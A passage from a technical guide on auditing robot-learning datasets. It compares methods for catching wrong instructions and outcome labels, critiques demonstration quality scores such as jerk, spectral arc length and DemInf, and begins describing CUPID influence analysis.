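Holk and colleagues gave 30 per cent of the episodes in several datasets a wrong instruction and compared MMPF with other methods. The best known of these methods is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. It trains a classifier on part of the dataset, predicts the tasks of the remaining episodes, and repeats this until every episode has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. The threshold for each task is the average probability that the classifier assigns to that task among episodes with its label. If an episode labelled "plate" has a predicted probability for "cup" above the "cup" threshold, confident learning counts it as probably a "cup" episode.

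The team used four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot learning. It injected errors in two ways, by swapping the labels of similar-looking episodes from different tasks and by mislabelling clusters of similar episodes within a task. It measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5. MMPF scored at least 0.99 in all eight tests, while confident learning ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. MMPF suggested the correct label for every error it caught.

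These results probably overstate MMPF's performance. The team chose which labels to corrupt using the same video embeddings that MMPF later searched, and it acknowledges that this and the clear separation between LIBERO's tasks made correction easier. On two real-robot datasets, the team picked the incorrect labels at random. MMPF's AUROC was still above 0.99, and its suggested labels were right for 97.9 and 94.9 per cent of the errors it caught. Confident learning ranked the episodes almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.985, but its suggestions were right only 67.2 and 85.6 per cent of the time.

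To test whether cleaner labels produce better policies, the team removed the flagged episodes from the LIBERO datasets and trained three policies on each version. The table gives average success rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Test | No removal | Confident learning | MMPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% (50.6–66.7) | 62.8% (60.2–65.4) | 77.5% (71.8–83.2) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% (58.3–82.4) | 66.2% (53.5–78.9) | 76.7% (62.7–90.6) |
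| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% (41.6–60.4) | 52.3% (46.0–58.7) | 51.2% (39.9–62.4) |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% (75.6–96.7) | 85.8% (80.8–90.9) | 83.2% (78.6–87.8) |
| LIBERO-Object, instructions swapped | 15.0% (6.0–24.0) | 30.8% (28.1–33.5) | 30.9% (25.8–36.0) |

In the standard tests, MMPF gives a clear gain only on LIBERO-Goal. Holk and colleagues suggest that in LIBERO-Object a policy can tell from the scene which object to pick up, so wrong instructions do little damage. They tested this by keeping each scene the same and asking for a different object, for example milk in the scene where the training task was to pick up alphabet soup. Without removal, the policies grasped the familiar but wrong object in 40.3 per cent of trials and the requested one in 28.3 per cent. After removal with MMPF, they grasped the familiar object in 14.3 per cent and the requested one in 41.4 per cent. The team gives no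 confidence intervals for these rates.

A standard success rate can therefore hide the harm from wrong instructions. To judge whether the labels are good enough, an auditor should include trials in which the scene suggests one task and the instruction specifies another. In those trials, confident learning raised success as much as MMPF did but had a slightly higher rate of wrong grasps, 19.6 per cent.

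Removal can also make a policy worse. With another method, LEMoN, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 51.0 to 17.0 per cent.

### Removing or relabelling

An episode with a mismatched label still contains a sound demonstration, so deleting it also discards useful movement data. Holk and colleagues compared both remedies on a real robot, using 1,260 demonstrations of looking at, driving to, picking up and placing a mug or a paper. They tested each policy in 80 trials, 20 of them for placing.

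| Treatment of flagged episodes | Success, all stages | 95% interval | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 63.2–82.1 | 50% |
| Removed, confident learning | 67.5% | 56.6–76.8 | 60% |
| Removed, MMPF | 78.8% | 68.6–86.3 | 40% |
| Relabelled, confident learning | 85.0% | 75.6–91.2 | 40% |
| Relabelled, MMPF | 90.0% | 81.5–94.8 | 65% |

The five-point gain from removal with MMPF could easily be chance. The gain from relabelling is better supported, with an interval of about 4 to 28 points. The difference between relabelling and removal is borderline, since its interval just includes zero. These intervals reflect only the number of trials, not variation between training runs.

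On the bottle and mug dataset, relabelling with MMPF raised success from 62.5 to 77.5 per cent in 40 trials per policy, though chance could again explain the difference. Relabelling with confident learning gave 60.0 per cent. About a third of the corrections it suggested for real errors were wrong, so it often replaced one bad instruction with another.

Whether automatic relabelling helps depends on how many flags are correct. Suppose a share $P$ of the flagged episodes really are mislabelled, and the software suggests the right label for a share $c$ of those. Relabelling then fixes a share $Pc$ of the flagged episodes and spoils the $1-P$ that were correct to begin with, so it reduces the number of wrong labels only if

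$$Pc>1-P$$

This condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. Suppose a method catches 95 per cent of wrong labels and falsely flags 5 per cent of correct ones. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, 89 per cent of its flags are right. If 1 per cent are wrong, only 16 per cent of its flags are right, and relabelling every flagged example would spoil at least five good labels for each one it fixed. AUROC is the same in both cases, so a high value does not show that automatic relabelling is safe. MMPF raised far fewer false alarms than this hypothetical method in the bottle and mug test, but an auditor should still measure the share of correct flags on their own dataset by having people review some of them.

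The reviewers also need a good procedure. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used driving-image dataset. Their cheapest procedure, which asked 11 people whether each marked box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. The team concludes that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. A procedure that asked separately whether the box showed a real human and what the person was doing, and collected more answers for disputed boxes, introduced far fewer errors.

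Reviewers may also agree with whatever label they are shown. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared answers given with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of people choosing that class by about 17 percentage points, while for KITTI it made almost no difference. A reviewer of robot episodes should therefore watch the video and choose an instruction before seeing the recorded label or the software's suggestion.

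### When the same error keeps recurring

Confident learning and MMPF both check a label by comparing it with the other labels in the dataset. This works if errors are scattered, but if one site labels most of its plate episodes "cup", the classifier learns that convention and the vote among an episode's neighbours gives the wrong label. The entropy calculation doesn't catch the error, because a sensor looks highly reliable when 30 neighbours share the same wrong label.

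*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit of a dataset of scanned documents labelled by type. Seven students spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels, and about 10.5 per cent were wrong. The original release did not define its categories, and many of the errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 documents that the team moved out of the "letter" category, 84 per cent were memos.

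Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on 40,000 of these documents with eleven classifiers. People had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 per cent of the documents. Confident learning estimated the share at between 2.0 and 6.0 per cent and flagged only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of the bad labels. The most accurate classifier found the fewest bad labels, presumably because it had best learned the dataset's mistaken conventions.

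The injected errors in robot datasets don't test this fully, because 70 per cent of the labels stayed correct and the errors didn't come from misunderstood instructions. To look for systematic errors, an auditor should define each instruction in writing and have people check episodes from every combination of task, site and labelling team. If "put away" means the rack at one site and the cupboard at another, an auditor can't find the difference by comparing episodes from only one site.

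Vision-language models offer a partly independent check on task instructions because they learned the meaning of words from other data, but evidence for using them on robot instructions is limited. Holk and colleagues tested a method that compares embeddings to score how well an instruction matches an episode's video. On their two real-robot datasets, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and 0.88, well below confident learning, and suggested the right label for only 49.6 and 73.3 per cent of the errors it caught. Because the method compares embeddings, these results don't show how well a current model would do if it watched the video and described the task.

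*AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models to check labels in driving images and found 39 real errors in its KITTI test set, including vans labelled as cars. *CAST* (2025) used them to generate new instructions and matching actions for existing robot recordings. This can make a policy more responsive to the wording, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels already in the dataset. If a vision-language model wrote the original instructions, agreement from a similar model is weak evidence that they are correct, because both may make the same mistakes.

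MMPF also needs a fixed list of tasks with several episodes each, which limits its use on large datasets, where operators may describe one task in dozens of ways. Holk and colleagues leave freely worded instructions and naturally occurring errors to future work.

### Success and failure labels

Outcome labels often determine which episodes are used for training. Fang and colleagues, for example, kept only the DROID episodes marked successful. With this kind of filter, the policy is trained to imitate any failure mislabeled as a success. The filter also removes good demonstrations mislabeled as failures, which may mostly be awkward episodes with recoveries.

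When most runs fail, even a small rate of labelling errors can make the set of episodes marked successful unreliable. ArmnetBench, the collection of robot rollouts described earlier, has 830 successes and 2,288 failures. If 5 per cent of each had the wrong label, 114 failures would be marked successful alongside about 789 true successes, so about one in eight episodes marked successful would be a failure. An auditor should therefore measure the error rate among those episodes instead of relying on the average for the whole dataset.

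Many mistakes can't be seen in the final image. Suppose the instruction is to rinse a plate and then put it in the rack. If the robot racks the dirty plate, takes it out, rinses it and racks it again, the last frame looks correct. *TIMID* (Gallego, Salanova et al., 2026) studies mistakes of this kind, in which every action is correct but the order is wrong or two things that should not happen at once do. In one of its tasks, robots have to visit a green ball before a toy lion.

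Gallego and colleagues built a detector that takes a video, a description of the task and a description of a possible mistake, then scores each part of the video. Each training video needs only one label, stating whether the mistake occurs. If there is no mistake, training penalizes the highest score, which discourages false alarms. For videos that contain the mistake, training raises the few highest scores, so the detector learns where it happens. They report that the detector found several types of mistake and that ordinary vision-language models lacked the necessary reasoning about time.

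The detector is of limited use for a general audit because the team trained a separate version for each type of mistake, so someone has to anticipate each type. Its dataset had over 1,000 simulated videos but only eight of real robots. The team tested only detection, so its work does not show how much wrong outcome labels harm a trained policy.

For a known task, simpler checks may be enough. The developer can define success so that two people would apply the definition the same way, such as "the plate stands in a slot, the gripper is open, and the plate is still there two seconds later". The recording must then include those two seconds. Someone other than the operator should label a sample of the recordings without seeing the first label, and the auditor should review every disagreement.

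### What label audits of driving data found

Driving datasets have had more thorough label audits than robot datasets. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) had people mark every visible object in KITTI and in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. The strict count includes only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that the annotators largely agreed on.

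| Dataset and error | Broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| KITTI, misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| KITTI, wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, missing box | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Cityscapes, misplaced box | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Cityscapes, wrong class | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The broad count for KITTI includes regions that its makers deliberately left unlabelled, which explains part of the large difference. Wrong classes, the closest equivalent of a wrong instruction, were the rarest error under either rule. Missing labels were far more common in the broad count. For the dish-rack robot, a missing label would be an episode where a hand appears but nobody added the tag. The auditor would then undercount the situations that matter most for safety, and a check of existing tags alone would not find the omission.

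In a sample of 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues (2025) found 206 more that had no box or a badly placed one, after excluding small, ambiguous and deliberately unlabelled figures. That is at least 18 per cent of the combined total. Software helped to find such errors quickly, but it missed up to 66 per cent of them under looser rules, mainly because the detection models also failed to detect those pedestrians.

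The 2026 audit also tested three specialised methods for finding label errors. Earlier studies had evaluated these methods mainly on artificial errors. At their best settings, they each found at most 34 per cent of KITTI's real errors, while simply ranking unmatched detections by the detector's confidence found 62 per cent. Methods that do well on injected errors in robot data could likewise miss many real ones.

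Some driving labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined boxes that people had fitted to laser scans. A scan takes about a tenth of a second, during which a car on a motorway can move three metres, but every box in a scan gets the same timestamp. The team estimated each vehicle's motion and found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and tended to grow with speed. The team checked only ten sequences from each of three datasets and chose the ones with the fastest traffic from one of them, Argoverse 2, so typical errors are probably smaller.

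The team found the fault by checking whether the labels fitted the time of each laser measurement and a physically possible path. Comparing these boxes with one another wouldn't expose it, because similar vehicles have similar errors. An auditor of robot data can check event tags the same way. If a tag marks the gripper closing on the plate at 3.2 seconds, the gripper's readings should show it closing then.

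Correcting labels does not prevent the same errors in the next batch. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study of labelling for driving systems, participants blamed recurring errors on unclear requirements and the lack of a feedback loop. An auditor should ask to see how the labelling instructions changed after the last set of errors, and check whether episodes labelled since then contain fewer of those errors.

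## Scoring demonstrations before a policy is trained

An episode can have intact files, synchronized streams and the right instruction and still show an operator fumbling for the plate. Watching 100,000 episodes to find the clumsy ones is impractical, so researchers have proposed scores that rank demonstrations before policy training. The simplest scores take seconds to compute. But filtering by a score that identifies unskilled operators can still remove the wrong episodes, and several popular scores mostly measure episode length.

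### Smoothness and jerk

RINSE, a pair of smoothness scores from Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, rests on the idea that skilled people move smoothly while unsteady operators give the policy contradictory targets. With squared-error training, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\lVert\pi_\theta(s)-\mu^*(s)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Var}(a\mid s)\big]$$

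Here $\mu^*(s)$ is the average demonstrated action in state $s$. Training can reduce only the first part of the loss. The second part is the variance of the demonstrated actions around their average, and the loss cannot fall below it. Suppose 60 per cent of the data comes from steady operators with a variance of 1 and 40 per cent from unsteady ones with a variance of 9. If both groups have the same average action, the minimum loss is 4.2, and keeping only the steady operators' data lowers it to 1.

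Mean jerk, the oldest smoothness score, uses only the position of the robot's hand. Suppose a hand carrying a plate is at 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 12 centimetres at successive time steps. Subtracting each position from the next gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Repeating this gives 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, and a third round gives 0, −1, −1, 0. The score is the average size of these last four numbers, 0.5. If a less steady operator is one centimetre ahead at the third reading and one behind at the fifth, the positions are 0, 1, 4, 6, 8, 11 and 12. The third differences are then −3, 1, 1, −3, and the score is 2, four times as high.

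The software divides the result by the cube of the time step to convert it to physical units, which also amplifies sensor noise. Because jerk is inversely proportional to the cube of a movement's duration, the same movement at half speed has an eighth of the jerk, so slow operators score better.

RINSE's first score, Spectral Arc Length (SAL), uses the hand's speed. A Fourier transform splits the speed trace into frequencies, and SAL measures the length of the curve that plots log-amplitude against frequency:

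$$\mathrm{SAL}=-\sum_{k}\sqrt{\Delta f^2+\Delta L_k^2}$$

The sum runs over the $T/2$ gaps between neighbouring frequencies, where $T$ is the number of recorded steps, $\Delta f$ is the width of each gap, and $\Delta L_k$ is the change in log-amplitude across the $k$-th gap. A demonstration made of a few smooth movements has a short curve and a score near zero, while one with many small corrections has a long, jagged curve.

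The second score, Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED), uses the hand's position and orientation and the moments when the gripper opens or closes. The software cuts the episode at those moments, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and averages the distance between the recorded poses $z_t$ and the curve's poses $\tilde z_s$:

$$\mathrm{TED}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(t,s)\in P}d(z_t,\tilde z_s)$$

$P$ is the list of pairs that best aligns the two in time. Because of the cuts, the sudden change of motion at a grasp should not count against the operator.

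Both scores take less than a second per episode to compute. In a simulated two-armed task called Transport, policies trained on the 50 episodes with the best SAL succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for policies trained on all 300. On a real arm that pushed a block, training on the 100 episodes with the best TED gave 88 per cent success, compared with 68 per cent for the full dataset of 200 and an average of 59 per cent for three random halves. With 25 trials per policy, the gain over the full dataset could be due to chance, but the gain over the random halves is better supported. Filtering didn't help on the simulated nut task, where 50 selected episodes did about as well as all 300.

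Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth movement can be a poor one, and assume someone has already removed failed episodes. For example, a smooth detour can score well, but Maniformer's policies copied detours almost in full.

### Total spectral power

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose an even cheaper score. They apply a Fourier transform to each coordinate of the hand's position and add up the power at every frequency:

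$$W=\sum_{\Omega}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\lvert X_d(\Omega)\rvert^2$$

A low $W$ is supposed to indicate smooth motion. Ranking a dataset of 300 demonstrations took about 10 seconds. In the most practical test, five older adults at a retirement facility each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave, and the researchers fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 separately on each person's data. Keeping only the best 60 per cent of demonstrations by $W$ raised average success from 15 to 38 per cent, with 20 trials per policy.

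However, the published formula doesn't measure smoothness. By a standard result, Parseval's theorem, power summed over all frequencies equals

$$W=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t\rVert^2$$

so $W$ depends on the length of the recording and the hand's distance from the origin of the coordinates, and it makes no difference whether the power lies at low or high frequencies. For the smooth plate path above, $W$ is 7 × 392 = 2,744. For the wobbly path it is 7 × 382 = 2,674, which is slightly better. Moving the origin back by 50 centimetres raises the first figure to 154,644. Subtracting each path's average position would remove the dependence on the origin, but the wobbly path would still come out ahead, with 910 against 980.

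The score probably worked because unskilled operators take longer, unless the software includes a step that the formula leaves out. Sojib and colleagues note that demonstrations in their main novice dataset are longer than those in robomimic, the multi-operator collection described earlier. An auditor can get the same information by counting frames. The developers deliberately left task success out of the score to keep useful recoveries.

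### Mutual information between states and actions

Demonstration Information Estimation (DemInf) addresses a different problem, operators who do unpredictable things. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score each episode by its contribution to

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions, which measures how varied they are, and $H(A\mid S)$ is the entropy that remains once the state is known. $I$ is the first minus the second. Suppose a plate is equally often on the left and on the right. If the operator always reaches towards the plate, the actions have 1 bit of entropy and none remains once the state is known, so $I$ is 1 − 0 = 1. If the operator reaches left or right at random, $I$ is 1 − 1 = 0. If the operator always reaches left, $I$ is 0 − 0 = 0. A high value requires actions that vary and that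 can be predicted from the robot's observations.

The inputs are the camera images or object positions, the robot's state and short chunks of actions. Two neural networks compress the states and the actions into short lists of numbers. For each recorded moment $i$, the software finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where a neighbour has to be close in both state and action. It then counts how many moments have a state within that distance ($n_s$) and how many have an action within it ($n_a$):

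$$\hat I_i\propto-\psi(n_{s,i}+1)-\psi(n_{a,i}+1)$$

The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. If the operator did something unusual for the situation, the nearest neighbour in both state and action is far away, many other states fall within that distance, and the score drops. An episode's score is the average over its moments. Hejna and colleagues advise against deleting individual moments, because the exact instant of a grasp is hard to predict and filtering by moment would remove the grasps.

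Sojib and colleagues needed about 300 minutes to rank a dataset with DemInf. In its developers' tests, filtering a simulated can-moving dataset improved image-based policies by over 10 per cent. On a real dish-rack task, the ranking matched human quality labels exactly, although operators had made half of those demonstrations bad on purpose. On a harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on the selected half worked much better than training on a random half but slightly worse than training on everything, so the discarded episodes were still useful despite their poor quality.

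Long pauses can inflate an episode's score because a robot that stands still is very predictable. A mistake that most operators make in the same way can inflate it for the same reason. In principle, low mutual information could also indicate that an operator sees more than the robot does, but ranking episodes against one another won't reveal this fault if every episode has it.

### Progress and duplicates

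The three approaches above rank whole episodes. SCIZOR, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, removes individual time steps instead, so a failed grasp can go while the successful second attempt stays. Its developers train a network on pairs of images from the same episode to guess how much time passed between them. This needs no human labels, since the timestamps supply the answers. For a segment that lasts $T$ seconds and looks like $T_p$ seconds of typical progress, the score is

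$$V=T-T_p$$

If the arm spends two seconds missing a plate and the images show only half a second's worth of progress, $V$ is 1.5. The software spreads these values over individual steps, averages each step's value with the mean for its episode, and removes steps that score above 0.58. A second filter compares images and actions together and removes near-duplicates. The computation goes into training the progress network and running large pretrained image and video networks over the whole dataset.

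Zhang and colleagues report that filtering with SCIZOR improved on training with the full dataset by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic, 8.1 on Open X-Embodiment and 32.9 on real-robot data that mixes a policy's own runs with human corrections. SCIZOR removed only 7.9 per cent of the real-robot data. The researchers chose the thresholds by training policies on robomimic and Open X-Embodiment, so only the real-robot result is an independent test. SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2 points on the real-robot data but didn't beat it on robomimic, where each operator's skill affects whole episodes.

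SCIZOR assumes that most of the data is good and that a task advances steadily. The second assumption fails for stirring a pot or waiting for someone's hand to move away. SCIZOR could therefore delete safe waits, as an idle filter could.

### Skill, length and success

In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, independent researcher Bassi (2026) tested RINSE's scores on real operators, using the skill labels in robomimic's can-moving dataset. SAL separated the worst operators from the best with an AUROC of 0.952, but episode length alone reached 0.957. The worst operators averaged 304 steps and the best 143. A longer recording has more frequency steps in the SAL sum, and each one adds some noise.

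Bassi then compared only episodes of similar length. In the narrowest group, SAL fell to 0.628 and mean jerk rose from 0.584 to 0.896. That group had just seven episodes by the worst operators, so the exact values are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in wider groups and in the nut task.

Demonstration length has some value as a signal, since slow, hesitant demonstrations can produce slow policies. But if a quality score mostly reflects length, an auditor should filter by length explicitly, because doing so also removes long episodes that contain a recovery or a wait for a person.

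Measuring skill and predicting success can also require different scores. Bassi tested scores against the success labels of 3,900 machine-generated episodes of the can task, all exactly 150 steps long, of which 18.4 per cent succeeded. Jerk had an AUROC of 0.706 and SAL had 0.454. TED, at 0.376, tended to rate failures as better than successes. In one failed episode that Bassi examined, the arm hovered while the gripper opened and closed. A smooth curve fits hovering closely, but it fits the large, committed movement needed for a successful grasp less well.

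For each score, he trained policies on the half of the episodes that it ranked best. The first column shows results for a policy that outputs a mixture of bell curves, with ten training runs per row. The second shows results for a diffusion policy, with five runs per row.

| Training episodes | Mixture policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes only | 89.2% | 54.4% |
| Random half | 36.0% | 11.6% |
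| Best half by jerk | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Best half by SAL | 33.2% | not run |
| Best half by path length | 31.0% | not run |
| Best half by TED | 24.0% | 9.2% |

After five runs, filtering by any of the four scores seemed to harm the mixture policy. After ten, only the harm from TED remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Filtering by jerk made no clear difference to the mixture policy but clearly helped the diffusion policy, so the value of a score can depend on the policy.

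This test is stricter than RINSE's intended use, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that failed episodes have already been removed. Bassi also reimplemented TED from their description, and human failures may look different from a machine's. The result still matters to anyone considering a smoothness score for finding failed episodes.

### Tests with early gripper releases

A researcher can test whether a score detects a particular fault by adding that fault to demonstrations. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, did this in a simple pick-and-place simulator with scripted demonstrations, 40 per cent of them defective. In one experiment the defects were mainly shaky actions, tremor and episodes cut short. In another, the gripper opened while the arm was still carrying the object.

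An isolation forest, which flags episodes with unusual action statistics, detected the first kind of defect with an AUROC of 0.968. Its AUROC on early releases was 0.543, about the same as guessing. Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.244 on early releases, so it rated the early release above the clean episode in about three of every four pairs. The result would have been 0.5 if the defect had left the measured motion unchanged, so something that Bedi doesn't identify must have made the defective recordings slightly smoother.

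The best detector of early releases compared each episode's states and actions with those of its nearest neighbours, and had an AUROC of 0.863. Policies trained on the episodes it selected succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent without curation and 62.7 per cent with perfect curation. Selecting by smoothness gave 27.3 per cent, but with three training runs the shortfall could be due to chance. Bedi says he chose the two kinds of defect so that one would show in the actions and the other only in the states, so some of the failures result from the design.

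The second test in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) used a bowl-carrying task in the LIBERO simulator, which models contact. The gripper opened during the lift in 64 of 80 demonstrations. Bedi used each score to select 60 episodes, trained three policies on each selection, and tested each policy in 30 trials. Policies trained without curation succeeded in 3.3 per cent of trials, and those trained on only the 16 clean episodes succeeded in 93.3 per cent.

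| Score | AUROC, full episodes | AUROC, equal lengths | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.000 | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average clean path | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Low variation in actions | 0.000 | 0.280 | 77.8% |

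The nearly perfect values in the first column come largely from episode length. Clean episodes ended after about 325 steps, while defective ones ran to the 500-step limit. Bedi counts five of the seven scores as affected. When he cut every episode to 324 steps, the isolation forest's value fell from 1.000 to below chance.

In the table, a score's AUROC for detecting defective episodes does not predict the success rate of the resulting policies. Gripper timing was the best detector, but it produced policies that succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time, while a score with an AUROC of 0.638 produced policies that succeeded 90.0 per cent of the time. The rank correlation calculated from the table is 0.07. Bedi reports −0.14, which leads to the same conclusion. He attributes the gripper timing result to the score keeping defective episodes with a late release and discarding some clean ones. AUROC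 averages over the whole ranking, but the policy learns only from the episodes above the cutoff.

These figures need caution. Any selection of 60 episodes must include at least 44 defective ones, so even a perfect score could only reduce the defective share from 80 to 73 per cent. Bedi doesn't explain how so small a change could raise success from 3.3 to 90 per cent. A small change may have been enough to decide whether the policy held or dropped the bowl, which would fit the wide spread between runs (the standard deviation for nearest neighbours was 41.7 points). Bedi didn't compare the results with a random selection of 60 episodes. The isolation forest, the nearest-neighbour score and the similarity score also used episodes already known to be clean, which an auditor may not have.

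Such results can be unstable. In a follow-up, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), five runs with one selection method on one task succeeded 90, 3, 0, 97 and 100 per cent of the time. They average 58 per cent, but the first three alone average 31 per cent. The paper mainly tested scoring the approach, descent, lift and transport separately, each with the score that suited it best. This was not the best method in any of the three tasks. The defect was only in the lift, and averaging in the other phases diluted the evidence of it. No phase had the same best score in all three tasks, so an auditor can't simply reuse a choice that worked on another task.

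All three papers are preprints by one author and use simulation and one kind of injected structural defect. They show that a method can detect defects well and still be a poor filter, but not how often this happens with real data. Bedi did not test DemInf or SCIZOR, so it is unknown how either would handle an early release.

### Why a smooth mistake escapes

If the gripper opens at the fourth reading in the smooth plate path from the jerk example, the plate falls while the hand continues to 12 centimetres. The hand's positions are the same as before, so the mean jerk is still 0.5. Adding the gripper command to the calculation would help only a little, because the gripper also opens once in a good episode.

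Whether an action is correct depends on the state. Opening the gripper is correct when the plate is in the rack but not when it is above the floor. Two operators could send the same commands, one with the rack in place and the other after someone had moved it 20 centimetres. Any score calculated from the actions alone will be the same for both episodes.

Bedi points out that such mistakes can also do more damage than shaky movement, because early releases all push the policy towards the same wrong action and don't cancel out as wobbles do.

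Scores that include the state may detect the mistake, but only if the recorded state shows it. If the recording contains only joint angles and the arm moves normally after the drop, the state doesn't show that the plate is missing either. The auditor then needs the camera images, a force reading or the gripper's measured width, which can show that the fingers have closed on nothing.

### Choosing a score and testing it

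Auditors should choose a score based on the faults that reviewers found in their video sample. For shaky control, mean jerk is a reasonable first choice if the auditor compares episodes of the same task and similar length. Mutual information suits data with inconsistent habits among operators, and SCIZOR suits episodes that contain stalls or failed attempts. For a known error such as an early release, a specific rule may be better than any general score. For example, the software could flag every episode in which the gripper opens while the plate is more than five centimetres from the rack.

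Before trusting a score, the auditor should calculate how well episode length alone separates good from bad episodes. If the score does no better, or loses its advantage among episodes of similar length, it adds no useful information beyond length. Operators can also record a few dozen episodes with deliberate mistakes of the kind that matters, to check whether the score ranks them low. Editing the gripper command in an old recording to simulate a dropped plate isn't enough, because the video would still show the robot holding the plate.

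A stricter cutoff removes more bad data but leaves less to learn from. Kulkarni and colleagues approximate the error after keeping $k$ episodes of $T$ steps as

$$\mathcal{E}(k)\approx\bar\sigma^2(k)+\frac{C\,d}{kT}$$

where $\bar\sigma^2(k)$ is the remaining scatter in the actions, $d$ is the complexity of the policy and $C$ is a constant. Deleting episodes lowers the first term and raises the second. Since nobody knows $C$ in advance, the auditor has to try several cutoffs. In the block-pushing task, keeping 150, 100 and 50 of 200 episodes by TED gave 80, 88 and 84 per cent, differences of one or two trials out of 25. Zhang and colleagues found that removing 30 per cent of steps for lack of progress worked best on robomimic, but 10 per cent worked best on Open X-Embodiment. The defect rate in the reviewed sample is a sensible starting point. Deleting a quarter of a dataset can't clean it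 if four fifths of it is bad.

At each cutoff, the auditor should count the episodes left in every cell of the coverage grid. Episodes with a hand near the dish rack are likely to be longer and less smooth than the rest, so a global cutoff may remove most of them. Ranking episodes within each cell prevents this.

The decisive test compares policies trained on the selected episodes, on all the episodes, and on a random selection of the same size from the same cells. Without the random selection, the developer can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of less data. The developer should use the policy design and action format planned for deployment, and train each version several times. Detecting a rise in success from 70 to 80 per cent takes about 290 physical trials of each version. The final trials should use kitchens that weren't used to choose the cutoff, and testers should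 record contacts and near misses along with success.

Until those results are in, the developer can store each episode's score without deleting any episodes. Lowering an episode's weight in training is milder than removing it. Kulkarni and colleagues used the weight $w=e^{-\lambda q}$, where $q$ is the episode's badness score, and set $\lambda$ so that an episode near the top of the ranking counted ten times as much as one near the bottom. A developer who later finds that the down-weighted episodes contained the only recoveries near people can restore their weight and train again.

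## Tracing a policy's failures back to its training data

Once a policy is trained, an auditor can run it, note which runs fail, and estimate how much each demonstration contributed to failures such as dropped plates. Scores calculated before training can't show this. A demonstration's influence is how the policy's performance would change if that demonstration had slightly more or less weight in training.

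The direct way to measure a demonstration's influence is to delete it, retrain the policy and test the policy again. Doing this for every demonstration in a dataset of 300 takes 300 training runs and thousands of trials. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the same effect from a single trained policy. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to robots.

### How CUPID works

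CUPID starts with a policy trained by behaviour cloning on all the demonstrations. The auditor then does the following:

1. Run the policy $m$ times and record what the robot observed and did at every step.
2. Give each rollout a return $R$ of +1 if the robot completed the task and −1 if it failed.
3. For each action in a demonstration and each action in a rollout, calculate how much training on the demonstrated action made the rollout action more likely.
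4. Add up these values for each demonstration, and reverse their sign if the rollout failed.
5. Rank the demonstrations by their totals.
6. Remove those at the bottom, retrain the policy and test it in new rollouts.

The same ranking can help a developer choose which newly collected demonstrations to add.

The calculation in step 3 is

$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

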